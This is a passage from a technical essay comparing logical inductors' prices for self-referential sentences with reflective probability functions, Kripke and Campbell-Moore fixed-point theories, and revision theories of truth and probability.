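Many philosophers reject this principle. One objection, due to Adam Elga, is that if you learn what your credence should have been before you learned this fact, the fact itself may be a reason to move away from that number. But the objection has no force when r is 0, since learning something that you thought possible cannot raise a credence of 0. Schechter therefore uses only this much:

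Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

For example, you should give no credence to "it is raining, and the rational credence that it is raining is 0". Let L be a sentence equivalent to "Cr(L) = 0". Then "L and Cr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so by the principle, Cr(L) = 0. But this is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. A sentence that we have proved should have a credence above 0, which contradicts Cr(L) = 0.

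Schechter considers five responses, each of which has a cost. We could:

- reject the principle, weak as it is;
- accept the contradiction, which does nothing about a related argument that every sentence has credence 1;
- deny that L has a rational credence, although it appears meaningful;
- split credence into a hierarchy of levels, so that no credence function covers the whole language;
- deny that "L and L" is equivalent to L.

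Continuous conditions alone do not solve this paradox. Suppose we replace "Cr(A) = 0" with a weight that is 1 when Cr(A) is 0 and falls continuously to 0 as Cr(A) rises to δ. The corresponding continuous principle is that, under this weighting, A is at most δ likely. Since the weight is 1 whenever Cr(A) is 0, the credence in "A and Cr(A) = 0" can be at most δ. If the principle holds exactly for every positive δ, this credence must be 0. This gives Schechter's principle again, so the same contradiction follows.

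A logical inductor's daily prices avoid the contradiction because their guarantees hold only approximately. Let L_n be equivalent to "P_n(L_n) = 0". A positive price makes L_n false, so provability induction forces the price towards 0. An approximate form of Schechter's principle also holds. For any e.c. sequence A_n, the price on day n of "A_n and P_n(A_n) = 0" tends to 0. But his next step fails, because L_n is true only if its price is exactly 0, and we know only that the price tends to 0. The price can't be exactly 0 every day from some point on, because L_n would then be true on all those days, and a trader could keep buying true sentences at price 0.

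This answer works for a reasoner that improves from day to day, but Schechter's paradox is about credences that are already ideal. The closest counterpart in logical induction is the limiting prices, and they violate his principle. Let Γ be Peano arithmetic, and let L be equivalent to "the limiting price of L is 0". If Γ refuted L, L's limiting price would be 0, which would make L true. But Γ refutes only false sentences, so it does not refute L. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every sentence that Γ doesn't refute has a positive limiting price. L therefore has a positive limiting price, which makes it false. The sentence "L is true and its limiting price is 0" is equivalent to L, so it also has a positive limiting price.

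## How does this compare with fixed-point theories of truth and probability?

A fixed point of a procedure is anything the procedure leaves unchanged. Each day's prices come from a fixed point, by the Fixed Point Lemma. Two earlier approaches to self-reference also rely on fixed points, but of very different procedures.

- In a logical inductor, the fixed point is a price list for one day, which stays the same when the procedure adds traders' demand to the prices. The list may still be wrong about which sentences are true.
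- In a theory that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed in 2013, the fixed point is a single probability function for a whole language, including sentences about that function. The procedure takes a function and finds others that describe it correctly. A fixed point describes itself correctly.
- In the theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975, the fixed point is an incomplete division of sentences into true and false. The procedure uses the sentences classified so far to classify more. At a fixed point it has nothing to add, although some sentences remain unclassified.

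### A probability function that describes itself

Christiano and colleagues were dissatisfied with the usual responses to Tarski's theorem, including Kripke's, which leaves the liar sentence without a truth value. In an excerpt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, they object that a language like Kripke's cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that nothing limits how many sentences are undefined. They propose giving these sentences probabilities instead.

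Start with a consistent theory T that includes arithmetic, and add a symbol P to its language. The aim is to find a function Pr that P can stand for. Pr must give a probability to every sentence of the extended language, obey the laws of probability, and give probability 1 to every theorem of T. It can't be exactly right about itself, for the reason Campbell-Moore's proof gives. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

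if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This is the reflection principle. The intervals are open, so they exclude their endpoints. If Pr(φ) is 0.7, then Pr assigns probability 1 to P(φ) lying between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not assign probability 1 to P(φ) being exactly 0.7, or even at least 0.7.

A partial converse follows:

if Pr("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b.

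For example, if Pr(φ) were below a, Pr would assign probability 1 to P(φ) being below a, and therefore probability 0 to P(φ) being in the interval from a to b.

Now let G be a p-liar for this function, a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < p".

1. Suppose Pr(G) is above p. Then Pr is certain that P(G) is above p, so it gives G probability 0, which is not above p.
2. Suppose Pr(G) is below p. Then Pr is certain that P(G) is below p, so it gives G probability 1, which is not below p.

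Therefore Pr(G) is exactly p, yet Pr also assigns probability p to the sentence "P(G) < p". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates this with a threshold of 30%. The function assigns about a 30% chance to G's probability being slightly under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being slightly over, but assigns probability 1 to its being between 0.2999 and 0.30001. A logical inductor's price for a p-liar, by contrast, only tends to p, and on each day it is definitely either below the threshold or not.

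### Why such a function exists

Let A be the set of all functions that obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to the theorems of T. For each function Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of functions in A that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever Q(φ) lies between a and b. We are looking for a function Pr that belongs to its own set, f(Pr).

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, because f produces a set of functions instead of a single one. (A correct description of Q leaves open how likely many other sentences are.) Christiano and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which covers this case. Besides some standard conditions on A, it requires the following:

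- f(Q) is never empty. To find a member, take a model of T, let P stand for Q in it, and give each sentence probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true there.
- f(Q) contains all mixtures of its members. If two functions are both certain of a sentence, so is any mixture of them.
- f respects limits. If Q_1, Q_2, … approach Q, and functions R_1, R_2, … that describe them correctly approach R, then R describes Q correctly.

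The last condition is why the intervals are open. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then so is Q_i(φ) for every large enough i. The corresponding R_i assign probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and so does their limit R. This step would fail with closed intervals. Suppose Q_1(φ), Q_2(φ), … are 0.79, 0.799, 0.7999, …, with limit 0.8. Every R_i may assign probability 1 to "P(φ) < 0.8", so R may too, which would give the correct statement "P(φ) ≥ 0.8" probability 0. Logical induction similarly restricts traders to continuous orders, because a sharp test at a single number would break the fixed point argument.

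The proof gives no method for calculating Pr, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. No program can calculate it, because Pr gives probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence. But a program can produce guesses that converge to such a function. Suppose it considers a range of possible probabilities for each of finitely many sentences. If no suitable function fits those ranges, a long enough search will show this, because A is compact and every violation of the requirements can be detected at some finite precision. The program can therefore list ever narrower ranges and always use the first ones it hasn't ruled out. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are equally hard to compute, but its daily prices have useful properties long before they converge.

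### Certain of a shortfall that no fraction can measure

The reflection principle has a strange consequence when the threshold is 1. Let ε be a sentence equivalent to "P(ε) < 1". If Pr(ε) were below 1, Pr would assign probability 1 to "P(ε) < 1", and so to ε, which is a contradiction. Therefore Pr(ε) is 1, and "P(ε) < 1" also has probability 1. By the reflection principle, Pr also assigns probability 1 to P(ε) being above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on for every fraction below 1. Under Pr, then, P(ε) is less than 1 with probability 1, but by an amount smaller than any ordinary fraction.

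Campbell-Moore points out that this violates Gaifman's condition. The condition requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers 0 to n has F. Pr assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(ε) is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, but probability 0 to the claim that this holds for any particular n, and also to the claim that it holds for at least one of the first million values of n.

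The corresponding sentence for a logical inductor is "my price on day n is below $1". Its price tends to $1 but must be below $1 on infinitely many days, since otherwise a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly selling a false sentence for a full dollar. On each of those days the shortfall is an ordinary fraction, and it can be smaller on a later day, so the inductor doesn't need infinitely small numbers.

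### Do the limiting prices describe themselves?

The limiting prices of a logical inductor also form a single function that obeys the laws of probability, and a formula of arithmetic defines them. We can therefore state the reflection principle with P standing for P_∞, but the limiting prices can't satisfy it if the inductor's theory is consistent and includes arithmetic.

What prevents it is a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism:

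- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1;
- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0.

The proof of the second part uses a trader with $1. It spends up to 50 cents on one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, up to 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1 in total. Since Γ doesn't refute φ, some admissible world always makes all the shares worth $1 each. The trader would therefore exploit the market. The first part follows by the same argument with the negation of φ.

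The limiting prices do not satisfy the reflection principle, because if they did, a program could compute them, and no program can. Under the principle, whenever P_∞(φ) was between a and b, the sentence "a < P_∞(φ) < b" would have limiting price 1. By non-dogmatism, Γ would then prove that sentence. So we could calculate P_∞(φ) as precisely as we liked by searching Γ's proofs for a narrow enough interval. Γ could not prove that P_∞(φ) was in an interval that missed the true value, because it would also prove that P_∞(φ) was in a correct interval that didn't overlap with the wrong one, and so contradict itself.

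The same argument shows that if T has a computable list of axioms, the function of Christiano and colleagues must be dogmatic, meaning that it is certain of some statements about its own values that T can't prove. No function for such a theory can both satisfy the reflection principle and be certain only of what the theory proves.

Liar sentences about limiting prices also behave differently. Let Γ be Peano arithmetic, and let λ be equivalent to "the limiting price of λ is below 0.8". If Γ proved λ, the limiting price of λ would be 1 and λ would be false. If Γ refuted λ, the limiting price would be 0 and λ would be true. Since Γ proves only true sentences, it does neither, and the limiting price of λ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

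But that price need not be 80 cents. Traders push the price of a day-n liar towards the threshold because the deductive process eventually settles the sentence, but it never settles λ. A designer could give one trader enough money to hold the price of λ near 30 cents forever. λ would then be true, and the other traders could never collect on it.

### Trusting the limit on average

In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked whether there is a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) that meets two conditions for every sentence φ. Together, these conditions are weaker than the reflection principle.

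1. PA proves that the limiting price of φ exists and lies between 0 and 1.
2. E_n("P_∞(φ)") − P_n(φ) tends to 0.

Condition 2 resembles No Expected Net Update, but uses the limit instead of the price on a later day. Condition 2 concerns only an average, so the argument from computability doesn't rule it out.

The usual construction doesn't obviously meet even condition 1, because the proof that prices converge assumes that PA is consistent. Garrabrant considers adding an instruction to set all prices to 0 forever if the deductive process ever finds a contradiction. PA is consistent, so this never happens, but the added instruction lets PA prove that the limit exists whether or not PA is consistent.

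Condition 2 then fails even for "0 = 0", whose price tends to $1. PA proves that the limiting price of "0 = 0" is $1 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise, so the expected limiting price approaches the price of "PA is consistent". By non-dogmatism, that price has a limit below $1. If the limit is 90 cents, the inductor prices "0 = 0" at nearly $1, but its expected value for the limit of that price is about 90 cents.

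Garrabrant suggests starting instead from an inductor whose deductive process adds a sentence only if it is consistent with the sentences already listed. PA can prove that such a list never becomes contradictory. Each theorem enters the list on some day, and PA can check this by calculation and conclude that the theorem's limiting price is 1. This solves the problem for "0 = 0" and every other theorem, but sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes remain a problem.

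A commenter tried to prove condition 2 for a similar construction. The attempted proof relied on PA proving, for each late enough day n, that the price of φ on day n is within a given margin of its limit. The commenter later marked this step as false. PA can prove that there is some day after which the price stays within the margin, but it may not be able to prove this for any particular day.

The difficulty doesn't arise for a later day f(n) that a program can compute. For a fixed φ, the prices on days n and f(n) are within any given margin of each other once n is large enough, and running the pricing program gives a PA proof of each such fact. By provability induction, the inductor becomes nearly certain of these facts in time, and it remains nearly certain of them whether it conditions on PA being consistent or inconsistent. This confirms a second comment's conclusion that learning of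 PA's consistency should not change the expected price on day f(n). No calculation can compare today's price with the limit in this way. Neither comment answers Garrabrant's question.

### Kripke's partial truth predicate

Kripke's theory adds a predicate "is true" to the language of arithmetic and fills it in by stages.

1. At first, no sentence counts as true or false.
2. Arithmetic alone settles sentences that don't mention truth. "0 = 0" becomes true and "0 = 1" becomes false.
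3. These results settle sentences about them, so "'0 = 0' is true" becomes true. The next round settles sentences about that sentence, and so on.
4. The rounds continue, beyond any finite number of them, until another round adds nothing.

Unclassified sentences count as neither true nor false. The version Kripke emphasises evaluates compound sentences with the three-valued "strong Kleene" logic, in which "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and otherwise neither. Under these rules, results from earlier rounds never have to be withdrawn. At a fixed point, every sentence φ has the same status as "φ is true". Tarski showed that this is impossible when every sentence is either true or false.

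The procedure never classifies the liar as true or false, since the liar could become true only if it were already false. Starting the procedure with some sentences already classified leads to other fixed points, but *Modal definability in Kripke's theory of truth* explains that the liar is neither true nor false in any consistent fixed point. There are infinitely many independent truth-tellers, and for any finite list of them, every combination of true, false and neither occurs in some fixed point. Similarly, an inductor's designer can vary the prices of truth-tellers from day to day.

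Kripke's approach gives up some classical logic. If L is the liar sentence, then "L or not L" is neither true nor false. A logical inductor treats its own liar sentences classically. On a late day n, "χ_n or not χ_n" costs nearly $1, although χ_n costs about p.

### Probabilities that are only ranges

Campbell-Moore extends Kripke's construction to probability. She argues that one reason to allow self-referential sentences is that people can produce them by accident. In her example, a candidate called Smith declares a lack of confidence in everything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith becomes Prime Minister, the remark refers to itself.

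Her construction uses a set of possible worlds, each with its own probabilities for all the worlds. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls and tells an agent only whether it is yellow. In the world where the ball is blue, the agent gives probability 1/2 to that world and 1/2 to the world where it is red.

As in Kripke's theory, evaluation goes in rounds, but now in every world at once. At a given world, "φ has probability at least α" becomes

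- true if the worlds where φ is already true have total probability at least α;
- false if the worlds where φ is already false have total probability greater than 1 − α.

Otherwise it stays undecided. Take three worlds with probability 1/3 each, and let φ be true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. The probability of φ is then a range from 1/3 to 2/3, so "φ has probability at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" is undecided.

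The ordinary liar is undecided in every world, so its probability ranges from 0 to 1. The probability of a sentence π equivalent to "the probability of π is below 1/2" also ranges from 0 to 1 if the agent is certain what its own probabilities are. In that case, all the worlds the agent considers possible have the same probabilities, so π has the same status in all of them. If π were true in these worlds, its probability would be 1, which would make it false, and if it were false, its probability would be 0, which would make it true. So π is undecided in all of them.

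The trouble comes from the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities. If there are two worlds, and in each the agent assigns probability 1 to the other, then π can be true in the world where its probability is 0 and false in the world where its probability is 1. This is consistent because in each world the agent is wrong about its own probabilities.

### Introspection through a truth predicate

Finally, Campbell-Moore turns a fixed point into an ordinary two-valued model by leaving undecided sentences out of the predicate "is true" and undecided probability claims out of the probability predicate. A statement can then hold in the model without falling under "is true". For the introspective agent, the claim "π has probability at least 1/2" was undecided, so its negation holds in the model, but that negation does not fall under "is true".

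The simplest introspection principle for such statements is "if φ does not have probability at least α, then it is certain that φ does not have probability at least α". This fails for π. Campbell-Moore's version is "if it is true that φ does not have probability at least α, then this is certain". It holds trivially for π, because the "if" part is not satisfied. The simple principle works for positive claims, of the form "φ has probability at least α". She considers restricting introspection to these claims but rejects the restriction as unsystematic. Following Johannes Stern, she argues that the truth predicate should be used to move between a sentence and its name.

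The Introspection theorem for logical inductors does not apply to prices within a small margin of the bound. Campbell-Moore's principle has no margin and instead excludes statements without a truth value.

Her construction also satisfies a version of Gaifman's condition for ranges, provided that the probabilities at each world are countably additive. This is possible because every world contains only the standard natural numbers. Mercier and colleagues show that Gaifman's condition follows from the assumption that all models share this domain. But the same assumption gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so an arithmetical formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Therefore no program can even produce guesses that converge to the probabilities.

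| | Daily prices of a logical inductor | Function of Christiano and colleagues | Fixed points of Campbell-Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | two-valued | two-valued | three-valued, then a two-valued model |
| Value of a p-liar | tends to p | exactly p | range from 0 to 1, for an introspective agent |
| Value of a truth-teller | near 0, p or 1 | 0, p or 1 | 0, 1 or the whole range, for an introspective agent |
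| Can a program compute the values? | yes | no, but its guesses can converge to them | no, and no guesses converge to them |
| What the sentence refers to | a program's output on one day | the function itself | the probabilities at a world |

Much of the rest of the table follows from the last row. A day-n liar is about a program's output, so it is either true or false. In the other two theories, probabilities must be correct about themselves all at once, so these theories have to allow either an infinitely small error or sentences without a definite value.

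### Does the inductor escape only because it has no truth predicate?

A sceptic might call this comparison unfair. The language of arithmetic has no truth predicate for all its own sentences, so it cannot express the ordinary liar. Perhaps logical induction avoids the semantic paradox only because the paradox never arises.

However, Mercier and colleagues note that PA can define truth for all sentences up to any fixed level of complexity. Sentences about daily prices, including the p-liars, need only a low level because a finite calculation settles each of them. PA can therefore express "χ_n is true" and prove it equivalent to χ_n. No contradiction follows, even though this truth predicate applies to sentences that refer to their own prices.

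We can also add a general truth predicate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists over any theory whose axioms a program can list. Campbell-Moore gives such a list for a Kripke-style truth predicate. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Suppose L is true. Then it is true that L is not true.
2. By one of the axioms, it follows that the negation of L is true.
3. Another axiom rules out that a sentence and its negation are both true. So L is not true.
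4. This is what L states, so the theory has proved L.

The theory proves both L and "L is not true", so a logical inductor over it prices L at nearly $1 and "L is true" at nearly $0. This odd pair of prices comes from the theory's axioms about truth. The inductor's price for its own p-liars still tends to p, because the proof of Paradox Resistance works over any consistent theory that can describe the pricing program.

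Logical induction can't repair an inconsistent theory of truth. With the unrestricted truth predicate that Tarski considered, Γ includes "φ if and only if 'φ' is true" for every sentence φ, which makes it inconsistent. Once the contradiction appears in the deductive process, no admissible worlds remain in which to value a trader's shares, so no trader can exploit any market. Every computable market then counts as a logical inductor, whatever its prices.

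When Γ is consistent, logical inductors avoid the paradox because their prices can be wrong. If every true sentence about day n had to cost exactly $1 on that day, and every false one $0, then "costs $1 on day n" would be a truth predicate for those sentences, and the p-liar for day n would be as contradictory as the classical liar.

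## How does this compare with revision theories?

A revision theory starts from any guess about which sentences are true, re-evaluates every sentence using that guess, and repeats, without requiring the process to reach a fixed point. The truth values of some sentences eventually stop changing, while others keep changing, and the theory classifies sentences by these patterns. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the idea independently in the early 1980s, and a 1993 book by Gupta and Nuel Belnap became the standard account.

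Like a logical inductor, a revision theory produces an endless sequence of imperfect assignments. Under one natural rule, a p-liar's probability tends to p, as its price does in a logical inductor. But the sentence is true and false in a regular pattern, which cannot happen in a logical inductor.

### Revising a guess about truth

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a starting list of sentences that count as true.
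2. Evaluate every sentence by ordinary two-valued logic, reading "φ is true" as "φ is on the list".
3. Put the sentences that came out true on a new list.
4. Repeat with the new list.

Each list is a stage. Suppose the liar sentence L is missing from the starting list. Then "L is not true" is true at that stage, so L joins the next list. It drops off the list after that and keeps alternating forever. A truth-teller, "this sentence is true", keeps whatever status the starting list gave it.

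Because each stage uses two-valued logic, "L or not L" is always true. Revision can also settle sentences that most three-valued theories leave undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* gives this example:

- A: "B is true or C is true"
- B: "A is true"
- C: "A is not true"

Whether or not A is on the starting list, exactly one of B and C is on the next list, so A is on the list after that. From the third revision on, A and B are true and C is false.

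Gupta and Belnap treat the principle "'φ' is true if and only if φ" as a circular definition of truth. They hold that the meaning of "true" is the rule for revising lists of true sentences, not any single list. Campbell-Moore describes this as a drawback of keeping classical logic, since it is hard to identify any stage of the revision as the correct one.

### Resetting the probability to the last truth value

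A revision theory can revise probabilities instead of truth values, with each stage giving every sentence a number between 0 and 1. The simplest rule gives a sentence probability 1 if it was true at the previous stage and 0 if it was false.

Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of χ is below 0.8". If χ starts with probability 1, it is false, so its next probability is 0. That makes χ true, so its next probability is 1. The probabilities keep alternating between 1 and 0, and would do the same if the threshold were 0.1 or 0.99.

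Campbell-Moore's dissertation extends this rule to degrees of belief using possible worlds, as in her fixed-point construction. The new probability of a sentence at a world is the total weight that world gives to the worlds where the sentence was true at the previous stage. For example, an agent that gives weight 3/4 to worlds where a coin landed heads gives "heads" probability 3/4. With only one world, the rule reduces to copying the last truth value.

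Adding worlds doesn't stop the alternation if the agent is certain of its own probabilities. After the first revision, χ has the same probability in all the worlds the agent considers possible. So χ is true in all of them or in none, and its next probability is again 1 or 0.

### Counting how often a sentence has been true

*On the Probabilistic Convention T* (Leitgeb 2008) proposes a theory in which φ and "φ is true" always have the same probability. The ordinary liar sentence L then has probability 1/2, because L is equivalent to "L is not true", whose probability is 1 minus that of L.

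To show that the theory is consistent, Leitgeb used the frequency with which each sentence is true in a revision sequence. At each stage after the first, the sentence "φ is true" has the truth value that φ had one stage earlier. Over the first n stages, the two frequencies therefore differ by at most 1/n, and the difference disappears in the limit.

Leitgeb later extended this method to sentences about their own probabilities. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, states the rule as follows. The probability of φ at stage n is

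p_n(φ) = (number of stages before n at which φ was true) / n.

The table applies this rule to the 0.8-liar χ, with a starting guess of 0.

| Stage | Probability of χ | Is χ true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (the guess) | yes |
| 1 | 1/1 = 1 | no |
| 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | yes |
| 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes |
| 5 | 4/5 = 0.8 | no |
| 6 | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 | yes |
| 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | yes |
| 8 | 6/8 = 0.75 | yes |
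| 9 | 7/9 ≈ 0.778 | yes |
| 10 | 8/10 = 0.8 | no |

From stage 5 on, the verdicts repeat in blocks of five: false, true, true, true, true. At stage 5k, χ has been true 4k times, so its probability is exactly 0.8 and it is false. Its next four probabilities are

4k/(5k+1), (4k+1)/(5k+2), (4k+2)/(5k+3), (4k+3)/(5k+4).

The probabilities at stages 5k+1 through 5k+4 are all below 0.8, so χ is true four times in a row, and its probability returns to 0.8 at stage 5k+5. The lowest of the four, 4k/(5k+1), tends to 0.8 as k grows, so the whole sequence does too.

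Campbell-Moore states, without proof, the general result that the probability of a sentence χ equivalent to "my probability is below r" converges to r. This happens because χ is true whenever the frequency with which it has been true so far is below r, which raises the frequency, and false otherwise, which lowers it. After n stages, one more stage changes the frequency by at most about 1/n, so the swings around r shrink to zero.

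### Why an inductor cannot follow this pattern

An inductor's prices for the 0.8-liars χ_1, χ_2, … also tend to 0.8. But the truth values of these sentences can't keep repeating in blocks of five, because a trader who sold on every fifth day would exploit the market.

If a market used the running-frequency rule to set prices, a trader could exploit it. Suppose every fifth sentence is false and the rest are true, and the market prices χ_n on day n at the share of true sentences among χ_1, …, χ_{n−1}. Its late prices are all close to 80 cents, so a trader can sell each false sentence for about that much. The sale doesn't change the price, which depends only on earlier sentences, so the trader can repeat it forever.

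The running frequency approaches the threshold because each verdict corrects the count, whereas the inductor's price approaches it because traders respond to the price.

### The effect of the starting guess

The starting guess hardly matters for the 0.8-liar. Starting from 1 instead of 0 changes the first two verdicts from true and false to false and true. Either way, the probability at stage 2 is 1/2, and everything after that is the same.

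For other self-referential sentences, the guess can determine the limit. The table compares the running-frequency rule with the possible limit points of an inductor's prices.

| The sentence is true exactly when its probability is | Limit of the running frequency | Possible limit points for an inductor |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.8 | 0.8 from any guess | 0.8 |
| 0.8 or more | 1 if the guess is at least 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0, 0.8, 1 |
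| strictly between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.6 if the guess is in that range, otherwise 0 | 0, 0.3, 0.6 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 if the guess is 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0, 0.5 |

In the second row, the frequency never tends to 0.8. A truth-teller that starts out true stays true, so its frequency stays at 1. In the third row, the frequency can approach 0.6 but not 0.3, because a frequency just below 0.3 makes the sentence false and so falls further. An inductor's price can stay near a threshold like 0.3, because the market may clear there.

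In the last row, a guess of 0.5 makes the sentence true, so its next probability is 1, which makes it false. The following probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 2/4, 3/5, 3/6 and so on. The probability returns to exactly one half at every second stage, and the sentence is true at those stages and false at the others.

In a revision sequence, the single truth-teller keeps the verdict it got from the starting guess through all the finite stages. An inductor has no starting guess, and it can price one day's truth-teller near $1 and the next day's near $0.

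Starting guesses can also create false connections between sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Aladdin Yaqūb about two unrelated liar sentences. If they start with the same truth value, they can agree at every stage, so "the first is true if and only if the second is" looks like a settled truth. Yaqūb regards this as an artifact of the method.

Under the running-frequency rule, two separate 0.8-liars agree from stage 2 on, whatever their starting guesses, so the probability that they have the same truth value tends to 1. An inductor also prices two such sentences at about 80 cents each, but this only restricts the price of "both are true or both are false" to between about 60 cents and $1. That price would be 68 cents if the two were independent.

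### Frequencies that never settle

For some sentences, the frequency of truth across stages never converges. Campbell-Moore gives the example of a sentence δ that is true if its probability is below 0.4, false if it is above 0.6, and otherwise keeps its previous truth value. Its frequency keeps rising to about 0.6 and falling back to about 0.4. Each run of stages with the same truth value is about half as long as all the earlier stages together, so the swings never shrink.

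*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) discusses a sentence about truth whose verdict changes at stages 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on. The frequency of true verdicts so far is at least 2/3 at the end of each run of true verdicts and at most 1/3 at the end of each run of false ones. The clusters of sentences about digits of π that Garrabrant and colleagues describe have the same structure. An inductor can price each of those sentences at 50 cents because its prices don't have to match the frequency so far. A theory that defines probability as a frequency needs another way to choose a number.

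Campbell-Moore and colleagues choose a probability for each sentence based on how often it is true in each finite sample of revision stages. They use an ultrafilter, a rule that sorts collections of samples into large and small. Exactly one of any collection and its complement is large, and the overlap of two large collections is also large. A sentence has probability r if, for every positive margin, the samples in which its frequency of truth is within that margin of r form a large collection. Every sentence gets exactly one probability, but it may depend on the choice of ultrafilter.

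Even the ordinary liar could get probability 0 or 1 if the samples containing only even-numbered stages counted as a large collection. The paper prevents this by requiring that, for every n, the samples made up of unbroken runs of more than n stages form a large collection. A sentence whose truth value follows a repeating pattern then gets a probability equal to the fraction of the pattern in which it is true, so the liar gets 1/2 and a sentence that repeats "true, true, false" gets 2/3. The condition also gives φ and "φ is true" the same probability.

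It is less clear whether the earliest stages should count. If every stage has some weight, a sentence has probability 0 only if it is never true, though this requires infinitely small probabilities. But early stages also contain mistakes that come only from the starting guess. Campbell-Moore and colleagues show that giving every stage weight conflicts with ignoring these early mistakes, and they favour discarding the stages before the sequence begins to repeat. Similarly, mistakes on any finite number of days do not prevent prices from meeting the logical induction criterion.

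### Stages beyond the finite ones

Revision theorists also continue the sequence past all the finite stages. If no sentence counts as true at the start, one more sentence in the following list becomes true at each stage: "0 = 0", "'0 = 0' is true", "''0 = 0' is true' is true", and so on. The statement that they are all true is therefore false at every finite stage, although it ought to be true. Adding a stage ω after all the finite ones solves the problem. Every sentence whose truth value has settled keeps that value at stage ω, and the general statement becomes true at the next stage, ω + 1.

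Stage ω has no stage immediately before it, so the theory needs a rule for sentences that haven't settled. Herzberger counted them as not true. Gupta at first reset them to their starting values, and later he and Belnap allowed any choice of values.

For probabilities, carrying over only settled values is too weak. The 0.8-liar's running frequency approaches 0.8 without settling on any value, so its probability at stage ω could be anything. Campbell-Moore therefore proposes carrying over every closed property that holds from some stage on. A property is closed if, whenever all the probability assignments in a convergent sequence have it, their limit has it too. The 0.8-liar's probability eventually stays between 0.79 and 0.81, inclusive, and within every narrower range of this kind around 0.8. These properties are all closed, so the probability at stage ω must be exactly 0.8. "Below 1" is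 not closed, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … has limit 1. Campbell-Moore proves that some assignment always has all the required properties.

If the probability copies the last truth value, the same requirement instead makes the 0.8-liar's probability at stage ω either 0 or 1, since "either 0 or 1" is a closed property, and the rule allows both. Her dissertation also considers a weaker requirement that uses a generalised average, which doesn't change when the sequence shifts by a stage. The average of 1, 0, 1, 0, … is 1/2, so the 0.8-liar gets 1/2, and so does every other p-liar. A revision theory thus agrees with the inductor about p-liars only if it uses a suitable rule, such as the running frequency.

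The exact value of 0.8 lasts for only one stage. Since χ has probability 0.8 at stage ω, it is false there. After a limit stage, Campbell-Moore's rule restarts the count from that stage, so χ has probability 0 at stage ω + 1. The probability then rises through 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 back to 4/5, and the pattern of five begins again. The dissertation notes that every sentence has probability 0 or 1 immediately after a limit stage.

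Like Christiano and colleagues' function, the probabilities at these limit stages violate Gaifman's condition. Every sentence on a certain infinite list has probability 1, but "some sentence on this list is not true" also has probability 1.

### What a stage is and what a day is

A logical inductor has no day ω. Its limiting prices are the closest counterpart, but no further days follow them, and the limiting price of each day's liar sentence is $1 or $0 instead of 80 cents.

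A day's prices also take only a finite amount of computation. By contrast, a single revision gives every sentence of arithmetic its actual truth value, which no program can do. If Γ is Peano arithmetic, for example, "Γ is consistent" is true from the first revision on, whereas an inductor's price for it never approaches $1.

The two methods also apply to different sentences. A revision theory re-evaluates a single sentence χ, which is true at some stages and false at others. For an inductor, there is a new sentence χ_n each day, and each has one permanent truth value. If we gave χ_n to a revision theory, it would be true at every stage or at none, so its frequency would be 1 or 0, even though the inductor prices it at 80 cents on day n.

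Campbell-Moore and colleagues call their frequencies semantic probabilities and distinguish them from degrees of belief. For example, the statement that a coin landed heads would have a semantic probability of 1 or 0, however uncertain anybody was about the coin. They suggest that a person's degrees of belief should perhaps be weighted averages of the semantic probabilities the person considers possible. Someone who knew a sentence's semantic probability would then believe the sentence to that degree.

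## Is a price near the threshold the rational answer?

A logical inductor prices its 0.8-liars near 80 cents, which keeps efficient traders from making unlimited money. Philosophers often judge degrees of belief, or credences, by accuracy instead, which is how close they are to the truth. An agent that always stayed just below 80 cents would be more accurate about its 0.8-liars than an inductor is, because its low prices would make them all true. Whether that kind of accuracy counts in the agent's favour is disputed.

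Campbell-Moore gives an example adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is no good at pretending, so she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below one half. "Alice will be promoted" is therefore a 0.5-liar about Alice's credence.

### Caie's case for breaking the laws of probability

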